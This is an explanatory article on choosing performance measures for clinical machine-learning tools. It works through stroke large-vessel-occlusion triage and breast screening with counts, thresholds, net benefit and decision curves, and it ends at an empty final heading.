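# Choosing evaluation measures for clinical machine-learning tools from the decision they support: stroke triage and breast screening

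## What the measures mean, and the two clinical settings

Clinical machine-learning tools learn patterns from past patients' scans or records and use them to estimate whether a new patient has, or will develop, some condition. Hospitals use them to bring urgent scans to a specialist sooner, to help read X-rays, and to pick out people who need more tests. A tool's performance is usually reported as a handful of numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss 32 measures for tools that predict a yes-or-no outcome in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A tool can look excellent on one measure and poor on another, so the choice matters, and it should follow from the decision the tool is meant to improve.

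Stroke triage and breast cancer screening involve very different decisions. Doctors triaging a stroke need to quickly treat someone who is already ill, while those screening for breast cancer are looking for a disease that very few of the people they screen have.

### A suspected stroke

An ischaemic stroke occurs when a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, and a haemorrhagic stroke occurs when a vessel bleeds. Clot-dissolving drugs can help patients with an ischaemic stroke but badly harm those with a haemorrhagic one, so the hospital first does a plain CT scan (or an MRI) to rule out bleeding. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this scan as fast as possible and gives 25 minutes from arrival as a realistic target. Patients who qualify then receive the clot-dissolving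 drug, normally within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms.

Some clots lodge in one of the brain's major arteries, which is called a large vessel occlusion (LVO). Many patients with an LVO can have a second treatment, thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter through the arteries and pulls the clot out. To find out who might benefit, the hospital images the arteries, usually with CT angiography, a CT scan with a dye in the bloodstream that makes the vessels visible. Speed matters at every step. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five thrombectomy trials in which the odds of a better recovery at 90 days fell as the time from first symptoms to the start of the procedure increased.

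Many hospitals cannot perform thrombectomy. A patient taken to one of these has to transfer to a second hospital, and the transfer often waits until somebody has confirmed the occlusion on an angiogram. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* describes this wait as a bottleneck, because acquiring, processing and reading the angiogram all take minutes. The wait adds to the "door-in-door-out" time that stroke teams track, which is the interval between a patient's arrival at the first hospital and departure for the second.

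Software is used once the scanner has produced the images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the marketing of Viz.AI Contact, which analyses CT images of the brain and messages a specialist's phone if it finds a suspected blockage. Meanwhile, the front-line doctor reviews the images as usual, and the specialist still has to look at them on a proper workstation. Other software reorders the radiologist's reading list. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA, models a list in which flagged scans move to the front and which radiologists would otherwise read in order of arrival.

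Both are triage tools. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines such software as a tool that may prioritise scans or notify a clinician but gives the user nothing else from its analysis of the image. A radiologist still reads the scans that the software doesn't flag. So when a triage tool misses a stroke, the scan is read later than if it had been flagged, and possibly later than if there were no tool, because flagged scans go first.

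### A breast screening round

Breast screening tests women who have no symptoms. In England, the health service invites women from the age of 50 up to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women screened. It found no cancer in the other 991 or so.

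Two people read each mammogram, and a third can arbitrate. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes this double reading mandatory. Each woman is then either invited to the next round in three years' time or called back for more tests. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes the callback stage. The clinic takes further images, usually another mammogram and an ultrasound, and a clinician examines the breast. If there is reason to, someone also does a needle biopsy, taking a tissue sample for the laboratory. The biopsy, not the mammogram, determines whether a suspicious area is cancer.

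Software could be used at several points in this process. The best-known example is MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Sweden also has two radiologists read each mammogram as standard. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that in the trial's AI arm, software scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scores of 10 went to two. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image for the radiologists to consider. It therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and could influence what they saw in it.

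### One tool and 1,000 angiograms

The basic measures all come from a single table of counts, and it is easiest to see how with real numbers. Mastrianni and colleagues collected the published performance of 12 FDA-cleared tools that look for LVOs. On average, the tools flagged 92.4% of the scans that showed an LVO and left unflagged 91.4% of the scans that did not. For the share of scans with an LVO they used 12.5%. Apply those three figures to 1,000 angiograms and this is the result, in whole patients:

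| | LVO present | No LVO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 115 (true positives) | 75 (false positives) | 190 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 800 (true negatives) | 810 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 115 of 125, or 92%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 800 of 875, or 91%. Each uses a single column of the table, so it describes the tool's behaviour in people whose true state is already known.

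A doctor who gets an alert on her phone knows that the tool has flagged the scan and wants to know whether there is a clot, so she needs to read across the row instead. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 115 of 190, or about 61%. Roughly two in five alerts are therefore false, even though the tool is right about more than nine in ten scans in each column. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition, here 800 of the 810 in the bottom row, or about 99%.

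Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". In European breast screening, "recall" means asking a woman to come back for more tests, and the "recall rate" is the share of screened women who are asked back. A high recall rate may therefore be a problem for a screening programme, even though high recall is a good result in a machine-learning paper. Using "sensitivity" and "callback rate" avoids the confusion.

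The predictive values also depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition. If a hospital scanned more freely, so that only 5% of its angiograms showed an LVO, 1,000 scans would yield 46 true alerts and 81 false ones at the same sensitivity and specificity, and the PPV would drop to 36%. At a prevalence of 1%, which is close to the rate at which English screening finds breast cancer, it would be about 10%. The PPV falls even though the tool is unchanged, because testing more healthy people and fewer sick ones produces more false alerts and fewer true ones.

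The 12.5% prevalence comes from *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023), which reports 95 LVOs among 760 consecutive patients who had a CT angiogram for suspected stroke at one specialist centre. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* gives a much higher figure, about 30%, but that is the share among people who are having an ischaemic stroke. A hospital also scans people who turn out not to be having one, so to predict its own PPV it needs the prevalence among everyone it scans.

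Soun and colleagues also measured a real tool, RAPID LVO, in the 321 of those patients who came after its installation. Its sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 85%. The sensitivity was higher than the average cleared tool's, and LVOs were slightly more common among these patients (47 of 321, or nearly 15%), but the PPV was lower, at 53%, because the specificity was lower. When most patients don't have the condition, lowering specificity by a few percentage points adds many false alarms.

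These counts all depend on a record of who truly had the condition, and someone has to decide what goes into that record. Soun and colleagues used the radiologists' reports, which a specialist in brain imaging checked. RAPID LVO is approved only for certain arteries at the front of the brain, so if a patient had a clot elsewhere and the software did not flag it, the study counted a true negative. That is fair to the software, but a stroke doctor might well have wanted to know about the clot.

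This problem is harder in screening, because women whom the readers do not call back do not have a biopsy. Their missed cancers are found only later, some as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. It can therefore take years to complete the bottom row of a screening table, whereas the top row, which counts the women called back, is complete within weeks.

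### Moving the threshold

Most tools that give a yes or no first compute a score or a risk, which then has to be turned into an action. The decision threshold is the estimated risk at or above which the tool's user acts, for example by opening an alert, calling a woman back or starting a treatment. MASAI used a score cutoff in a similar way, with one reader for mammograms that scored 9 or lower and two for those that scored 10.

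Thresholds can move, and the four counts move with them. To study this, Mastrianni and colleagues drew a curve through the average performance of the 12 tools, on the assumption that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution both in patients with an LVO and in patients without one. If the two bells are equally wide, the arithmetic for the same 1,000 angiograms looks like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | LVOs flagged | LVOs missed | False alarms | PPV |
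|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97% | 80% | 122 | 3 | 175 | 41% |
| Average of the cleared tools | 92% | 91% | 115 | 10 | 75 | 61% |
| Higher | 82% | 97% | 103 | 22 | 26 | 80% |

The first and last rows are illustrative, not measurements of any product, but the pattern is general. Lowering the threshold finds seven more strokes but adds 100 false alarms. Raising it removes 49 false alarms but misses 12 more strokes. For a given tool and group of patients, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better tool. Which row is preferable depends on how bad a missed stroke is compared with a false alarm. That can't be determined from the table, but the formula for another measure, net benefit, includes such a judgement.

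The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm share (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. Each row of the table is one point on the curve. A threshold so strict that the tool flags nobody is at the bottom left, and one so lax that it flags everyone is at the top right. A good tool's curve bends towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and false alarms are few.

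The area under this curve, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It is the probability that the tool scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The example has 125 patients with an LVO and 875 without, which makes 109,375 possible pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs that the tool puts in the right order. A tool that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The curve behind the table has an AUC of about 0.98. All three rows share that value because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

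The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a predicted risk of 30% really means 30%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 patients given a risk of about 30% should turn out to have the condition. As a cruder check, the predicted risks for all 1,000 patients should add up to roughly the number of LVOs, 125. Van Calster and colleagues show how badly calibration can fail without affecting the AUC, using a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its predicted risks by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged but makes women at very high risk of cancer appear to be in hardly any danger.

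Calibration matters most when someone acts on a numerical risk estimate. A stroke triage tool that keeps to the FDA's definition shows the doctor only a flag, so the doctor has no predicted probability to compare with the outcome.

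## Stating the decision before choosing a measure

A flag does nothing for a patient until somebody responds to it. The same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another because the staff respond differently. An evaluation should therefore start with a written description of the decision, before anyone looks at performance figures. Six questions cover most of it:

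1. Who acts on the output?
2. What do they do when it is positive, and what do they do when it is negative?
3. What would have happened without the tool?
4. Who bears each kind of error, and can a later step correct it?
5. How fast does harm grow with delay?
6. Does the evaluation count patients, scans or lesions?

The answers should describe what staff actually do, which may not match the manual. The FDA's 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, warned that some of them might not know what this software was for. It reminded them that the software cannot rule out an occlusion and that an unflagged scan may still show one. A doctor who treats the absence of an alert as an all-clear is using the software for something it was not intended to do. Missing 8% of occlusions may be tolerable if a radiologist will soon read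 those scans anyway, but it is much worse if people stop looking because there was no alert.

The third question matters because a tool's benefit is how much it improves on what would have happened without it. If a radiologist already opens every suspected stroke scan within two minutes, an alert that arrives after three minutes is useless, however accurate it is.

Counting by woman instead of by image can change the results a great deal. A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two of each breast. Suppose that software leaves 98% of cancer-free images unflagged and that its errors on a woman's four images are independent. It would then leave only 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of cancer-free women unflagged, so the false-alarm rate would be 2% by image but about 8% by woman. Errors on images of the same woman probably tend to occur together, so the real rate by woman, which a clinic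 needs for planning, would lie between 2% and 8%.

The unit also matters while developers are still building a model. In *Beyond validation loss*, Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) worked on a test that detects a parasitic worm by its movement in fresh blood. Clotting stops the worms moving, so they needed a model to spot clotted samples from seven videos per patient. They tuned the same model twice, once for the best AUC over videos and once for the best AUC over patients. The two AUCs were uncorrelated across the settings they tried, so a good score per video was little guide to how well the model would do per patient. The version tuned on patients was much better at classifying patients, though they scored both versions on validation data, not on a fresh test set, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

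### The roles a tool can have

The most important thing about a tool's role is whether the usual process continues after a negative output. If it does, a patient whose condition the tool misses loses whatever benefit the tool might have added, but otherwise the patient may go undiagnosed.

When software reorders a reading list, the radiologist gets to an LVO later if the software missed it, and false alarms push other patients' scans back. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists both among the risks of such devices. Since both errors delay readings, the main measure should be the minutes saved, averaged over all patients with the condition, including those the tool missed. Sensitivity alone isn't enough, because a tool that flagged every scan would have a sensitivity of 100% but leave the list in its original order.

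Alerting a specialist differs slightly because the message bypasses the list. A patient the tool misses continues at the usual pace. A false alarm interrupts the specialist, who may respond more slowly to later alerts if too many are false. The measures to report are sensitivity, PPV, and the minutes until the specialist looks at the scan.

Other software marks suspicious spots for a reader, who looks at the whole image and makes the decision. A false mark can persuade the reader to call back a healthy woman, and an unmarked cancer can falsely reassure the reader. Both errors cause harm by influencing the reader's decision, so the right comparison is between radiologists' sensitivity and specificity with the marks and without them. The location of the marks matters too. If the software marks only a harmless spot in a breast that has a cancer elsewhere, the result counts as a success when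 scored by scan but a failure when scored by lesion.

Replacing the second reader in a double-reading programme with software removes a human check. The cancers that matter most are those that both the software and the remaining radiologist miss, and the software's own sensitivity is a poor guide to how many there are. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. One tool also finds 80, but 78 of those are ones the radiologist found, so together they find 82. A second tool finds only 70, but only 55 of those are ones the radiologist found, so together they find 95. An evaluation should therefore measure the whole reading process, comparing its cancer detection rate and callback rate with those of two human readers and then following up the interval cancers.

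The riskiest role for software is ruling out normal scans that nobody will then read. If software that reorders a reading list misses a stroke, a radiologist will still read the scan, although the patient may lose brain tissue or even the chance of treatment because of the delay. But if software wrongly rules out a mammogram, nobody reads it, and in England the woman's next invitation would come three years later. Until then, only symptoms would be likely to reveal the cancer. The most important measures are therefore sensitivity, the number of cancers among the unread scans and the share of reading saved. Negative predictive value is nearly useless here because, at 9 cancers per 1,000 women, even software that discarded mammograms at random would have a negative predictive value of 99.1%.

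Confusingly, ruling out low-risk examinations in breast screening is also called triage. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to send radiologists only the examinations that software scores as high-risk. In a retrospective study, this cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The paper also discusses a French study that used software as a safety net, to check mammograms that human readers had already classed as normal or benign. If the safety net misses a cancer, the woman is no worse off than she would have been without it, but each false alarm adds work and may lead to an unnecessary callback. Specificity is therefore the main concern for the safety net, while sensitivity is the main concern for the rule-out tool, although both are used in breast screening. The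 common rule "sensitivity for triage, specificity for screening" fails here because it bases the choice of measure on the setting and ignores the tool's role.

A tool can also select people for a further test. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared Mammo Risk, which estimates a woman's risk from a 3D mammogram, in November. A clinic might offer an MRI scan to women above a certain risk threshold and normal screening to everyone else. A woman whose risk the tool overestimated might then have an MRI scan she didn't need, while one whose risk it underestimated would get normal screening, as she would have without the tool. The clinic would want to know how many extra scans it takes to find one more cancer. It would also need the tool to be well calibrated around the threshold, which should reflect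 how the clinic weighs the two errors.

One product can have several roles. The software in MASAI, for example, both set the number of readers and marked images for them. Each role needs its own answers to the six questions.

### How US regulators separate the roles

The FDA created its class for triage software in 2018, in response to the application for Viz.ai's stroke tool. Software qualifies for the class based on what it does, not the disease it targets. The same class includes a tool that flags screening mammograms with suspicious findings, according to Innolitics.

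The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines this class and three others for software that detects or diagnoses:

| Class | What the software does | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Notifies clinicians of urgent scans, without marking the image or removing scans from the queue | Effective triage, for example a shorter time to review, plus results for the software alone |
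| Detection | Directs the reader's attention to parts of an image | Better performance by readers who use it |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer | Characterises lesions that someone has already identified | Better performance by readers who use it, plus results for the software alone |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds, locates and characterises disease | Better detection or diagnosis by readers who use it, plus results for the software alone, including accuracy of location where it gives one |

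For the three detection and diagnosis classes, the regulations suggest measures such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the ROC curve. The triage class has a looser requirement, "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness", with the example of time to review, which ends when a clinician looks at the scan. None of the four regulations explicitly requires the manufacturer to measure time to treatment, recovery or survival, so a hospital can't infer from clearance alone that a tool improves any of them.

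The four definitions also do not cover the two roles that remove a human check, which are replacing a second reader and clearing mammograms unread. Triage devices may not take scans out of the queue, detection and combined devices are not intended to replace the clinician's own review, and diagnosis devices leave all decisions to the clinician.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some devices in these classes from premarket review. The agency refused in a letter dated April 1, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives more of its reasoning. The FDA said that testing a device that detects lesions requires different methods from testing one that scores a lesion the user has picked out, so experience with one doesn't guarantee competence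 with the other. It had also reviewed several years of cleared applications under one product code and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from manufacturers that already had an authorised device of this kind, so choosing and carrying out the right test is evidently hard even with experience.

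The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device's performance changed. The FDA replied that, without a biopsy, a doctor looking at a screening mammogram can't tell for certain whether the software's flag is right. This matters for the fourth question because people can correct an error only if they can discover it.

### What the selection guides offer

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is the most elaborate of several published guides to choosing measures. A consortium of 73 experts developed it, using repeated surveys and workshops to reach agreement. Users begin by filling in a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task. It records, among other things, whether some errors are worse than others, how common each class is, how reliable the reference labels are and whether the software outputs scores. It also assigns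 the task to one of four categories: classifying a whole image, detecting objects, labelling every pixel, or labelling every pixel while keeping separate objects apart. Users then follow flowcharts to a set of measures.

For classifying whole images, the flowchart leads to up to four kinds of measure. The first summarises performance across all the classes. If some errors are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost for this, which gives each type of error its own weight. The other three are a measure for each class at a fixed threshold, a measure across thresholds (normally the AUC) and, if the user wants it, a measure of calibration. The pool of measures also includes net benefit.

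This is a good way to avoid choosing a measure out of habit, but the user has to supply the weights. The paper concentrates on measures that compare the software's output with a reference label. It lists speed as an optional addition, alongside memory use and carbon footprint, so speed seems to mean how fast the software runs. A stroke team needs to know how much sooner patients are seen, which can't be measured by comparing outputs with labels.

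The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics has published shorter recommendations for radiologists in *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025). They advise hospitals to test tools on their own data, involve clinicians in choosing the measures, and report predictive values at the local prevalence alongside sensitivity and specificity. They note that studies for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of around 50%. At that prevalence, the average LVO tool in the earlier example would have a PPV of 91% instead of 61%. The recommendations also warn against uncritical use of the Youden index, a popular method for picking a threshold, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. For trials, they recommend outcomes such as callback rates, interval cancers and waiting times for treatment.

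Their main worked example shows the limits of this approach. A tool for finding unexpected blood clots in the lungs has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. At a prevalence of 3%, its PPV is 37%, so 63% of its alerts are false, and Klontzas and colleagues conclude that deploying it would clearly be inadvisable. That doesn't follow from the PPV alone, because it also depends on what happens after an alert. If the tool only moves scans up a list, a false alarm means that a radiologist reads a normal scan early, and nearly two false alarms for each real clot might be well worth accepting. If the alerts lead doctors to order more scans or prescribe blood thinners unnecessarily, as Klontzas and colleagues fear, the same ratio might be far too high.

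Newer guides come closer to starting from the role. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) organises evaluation around screening, triage, second reading and confirmatory testing, and includes analysis of clinical utility. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, 2025) recommends considering predictive values for both screening and triage, which fits poorly with a rule that gives each setting one preferred measure. All of these guides are useful once a hospital has the six answers, but it has to work those out for itself.

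### The two cases

The stroke column below describes a tool that both alerts a specialist and reorders the reading list. The screening column describes software that replaces the second reader in a programme with England's three-year interval between screening rounds.

| | Stroke triage | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The stroke specialist and the radiologist | The remaining radiologist, and an arbiter if the radiologist and the software disagree |
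| After a positive output | They look at the scan immediately and, if they confirm an LVO, arrange thrombectomy or a transfer | The woman may be called back for more images and perhaps a biopsy |
| After a negative output | The radiologist reads the scan in its usual turn | If the radiologist also sees nothing, the next invitation comes in three years |
| Without the tool | The radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and the front-line doctor contacts the specialist | Two people read every mammogram |
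| Cost of a missed case | The patient waits longer for treatment; the usual reading can correct the error | The woman's diagnosis may come years later, unless the radiologist spots the cancer |
| Cost of a false alarm | The specialist loses time and other patients may wait; looking at the scan corrects the error | The woman has worry and further tests, and the clinic loses capacity; the assessment corrects the error |
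| How fast harm grows | Over minutes | Over months or years |
| Unit of counting | Patients with a suspected stroke | Women screened, per round |
| Measures that follow | Sensitivity; time saved for all patients with an LVO, including those the tool missed; PPV of the alerts | Cancer detection rate, specificity and callback rate of the whole reading process, compared with two human readers; interval cancers |

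## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Once a hospital has described its decision, it knows what follows a missed case and what follows a false alarm. To choose a threshold, it also has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more true case. In decision theory, this number, called the exchange rate, fixes the threshold, so a hospital that sets a threshold has chosen an exchange rate even if nobody discussed it.

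### From harms to a threshold

The argument goes back to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer about a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi set out its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. There is one illness and one effective treatment. The treatment gives a fixed benefit to a patient who has the illness, but only a fixed harm, such as the risk of complications, to a patient who doesn't.

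Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case, meaning how much better off a patient with the condition is if the doctor acts. Let H be the harm of acting on a false one. Acting gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > H/B.

The decision threshold t is the risk at which the expected benefit of treatment, tB, equals the expected harm, (1 − t)H, so t/(1 − t) = H/B. The exchange rate is the inverse, B/H = (1 − t)/t. Suppose ten patients each have a 10% risk. On average, one has the condition and nine do not, so treating all ten brings one benefit and nine harms. A doctor who is indifferent about treating them must think the benefit is nine times as large as the harm. A 10% threshold therefore corresponds to an exchange rate of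 nine false alarms per extra true case.

| Decision threshold | False alarms accepted per extra true case |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |

A threshold of 50% gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, although in medicine they are rarely equally bad.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats a published bowel cancer example that assigns a value of −100 to a missed cancer, −11 to a cancer found early, −1 to an unnecessary investigation and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Investigating someone with cancer therefore gains 89 and investigating someone without it loses 1, so the threshold for investigating is a 1 in 90 probability of cancer, or about 1.1%.

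The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though the disease and the prediction tool had not changed.

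Often the doctor can also do another test before treating. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Breast screening has several such steps. A false callback means some worry and more images for a woman, while a false diagnosis could lead to an unnecessary operation, so the risk that justifies a callback should be much lower than the risk that justifies surgery. The exchange rate therefore has to be set for each action rather than once for each disease.

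### The last patients flagged

An exchange rate of nine applies to patients whose risk is just above the threshold. Most flagged patients have a much higher risk, so the rate does not mean that nine in ten alerts will be false.

Among the 1,000 angiograms from earlier, the tool raised less than one false alarm per stroke found at the average threshold. But moving to the lower threshold added about 14 false alarms for each extra stroke found, and moving to the higher one removed about 4 for each extra stroke missed. A hospital should choose among the three thresholds based on the most false alarms it would accept to find one more stroke: the lowest threshold if that number is more than 14, the highest if it is fewer than 4, and the average one if it is in between. The PPV of 61% isn't enough to make this choice because it averages over all the alerts, including the easy ones.

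### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold into a performance measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their example was a surgeon who is removing a cancerous prostate and has to decide whether to remove the seminal vesicles, two glands next to it, as well. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains the dilemma. Sparing the tips of the glands helps to preserve continence, but if the cancer has already spread there, it may come back. The risk at which a patient would want the glands removed reveals how he weighs these outcomes, so Vickers and Elkin used that risk to weight the two kinds of error:

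net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of people tested. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive. Vickers and colleagues compare this weighting to converting a trader's dollar income and euro costs to the same currency before calculating profit.

Van Calster and colleagues calculate net benefit for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model mentioned earlier. Their data cover 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had cancer. The surgeon has to choose between an extensive operation, which suits a malignant tumour, and a conservative one, which suits a benign tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without. Its net benefit was

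414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

The unit is true positives per person, so this is as good as finding 44 cancers in every 100 women with no false alarms.

That sounds impressive, but nearly half of these women had cancer, so surgeons could have done well with no model. If they had operated extensively on everyone, the net benefit would have been

434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9) = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428.

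Operating extensively on nobody has a net benefit of zero. ADNEX beats the better of these two policies by only about 0.014.

Compared with giving every woman extensive surgery, using ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours that operation but leaves 20 women with cancer to have the conservative one. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary extensive operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations. The net gain of 116 is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women, with no extra missed cancers.

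In theory, any gain justifies using the model if doing so adds no expense or burden. When a test is itself burdensome, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect version of it to find one case, and subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. For ADNEX, an answer of 100 women would mean subtracting 0.01, leaving the model slightly ahead of extensive surgery for everyone, but an answer of 50 would mean subtracting 0.02, making surgery for everyone the better choice.

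Net benefit can also help choose between two models when one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. ADNEX had underestimated the risks in this group, which had 23% more cancers than it predicted. After Van Calster and colleagues corrected for this, more women reached the 10% threshold. Sensitivity rose from 95% to 98%, but specificity fell from 64% to 42%. The corrected model found about 13 more cancers and added about 105 unnecessary extensive operations, or roughly eight per additional cancer found. That is just under the limit of nine, so net benefit rose very slightly, to 0.444, even though accuracy and F1 both fell.

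### Reading a decision curve

People disagree about the right threshold, so Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit on the vertical axis against a range of thresholds on the horizontal axis. This graph is called a decision curve. One line represents the tool, another acting on everyone, and a flat line at zero acting on nobody. The highest line at a given threshold shows which option has the greatest net benefit there.

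Vickers and colleagues use a made-up study of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous, high-grade cancer. Doctors could do a biopsy on all of them, or first use a second test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. In 1,000 men, this test would find 40 of the 100 cancers and raise 90 false alarms. Putting these counts into the formula gives four points on each line:

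| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Use the test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.500 | −0.020 | 0 |

A man with a 5% threshold is so worried about cancer that he should skip the test and have the biopsy. At 10% or 20%, the test is the best option. At 40%, he dislikes biopsies so much that even a positive result shouldn't persuade him to have one.

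*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) derives the meaning of the two crossing points. Using a tool beats acting on nobody if the share of flagged people who have the condition is above the threshold, and it beats acting on everyone if the share of unflagged people who have the condition is below the threshold. In the prostate example, 40 of the 130 men who test positive (31%) have a high-grade cancer, as do 60 of the 870 who test negative (7%). The test is therefore the best of the three options at any threshold between 7% and 31%.

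The same check works for a stroke tool that shows only a flag. Among the 1,000 angiograms, 61% of the flagged scans and 1.2% of the unflagged ones showed an LVO. Alerting a specialist only to flagged scans is therefore better than alerting her to every scan, unless the hospital would accept more than 80 false alarms to catch one more stroke.

A tool whose curve is highest across the whole range of reasonable thresholds is the best choice for everyone whose threshold falls in that range, so people don't have to agree on a single number. ADNEX passed this test. Van Calster and colleagues found that it beat both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, a range that came from discussions with clinicians from several countries.

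Researchers agree less about how to handle chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its lead isn't statistically significant, because some choice has to be made. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, since net benefit would vary from one sample of patients to another. These positions are compatible. A hospital that must choose today should choose the leading option, but a wide margin of error is a good reason to collect more data before committing to a long contract.

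### How a tool can be worse than no tool

Decision curves assume that people act on the tool's risk estimates. If those estimates are wrong, acting on them can do more harm than ignoring the tool, even when it ranks patients well.

If a tool overestimates risk, it flags some patients whose true risk is below the threshold, and they get treatment they don't need. With enough of these patients, the share of flagged patients who have the condition drops below the threshold, and by Hoessly's rule it would be better to treat nobody. If the tool underestimates risk, patients who need treatment go without it, and treating everyone may be better.

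Dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100, as in the earlier example, would leave no woman at or above the 10% threshold. The net benefit would then be zero, compared with 0.428 for extensive surgery on everyone.

Real errors are usually smaller, and Rothblum and Yona ask what a doctor should do if she expects some miscalibration but doesn't know its direction. Suppose the right threshold is 5% and the tool puts a patient's risk at 4%. Treating him is a small mistake if the tool is correct, but leaving him untreated could be a large one if it has underestimated his risk, because at this threshold the benefit of acting on a true case is 19 times the harm of acting on a false one. Rothblum and Yona calculate the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss for a given amount of miscalibration, and when the benefit and harm are this unequal, it is lower than 5%. In a test on brain-injury data,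 they found realistic situations in which the adjusted threshold led to better decisions. Recalibrating on local patients is still preferable where there are enough of them, because it corrects the miscalibration rather than just limiting the loss it can cause.

### How many false alarms people would accept

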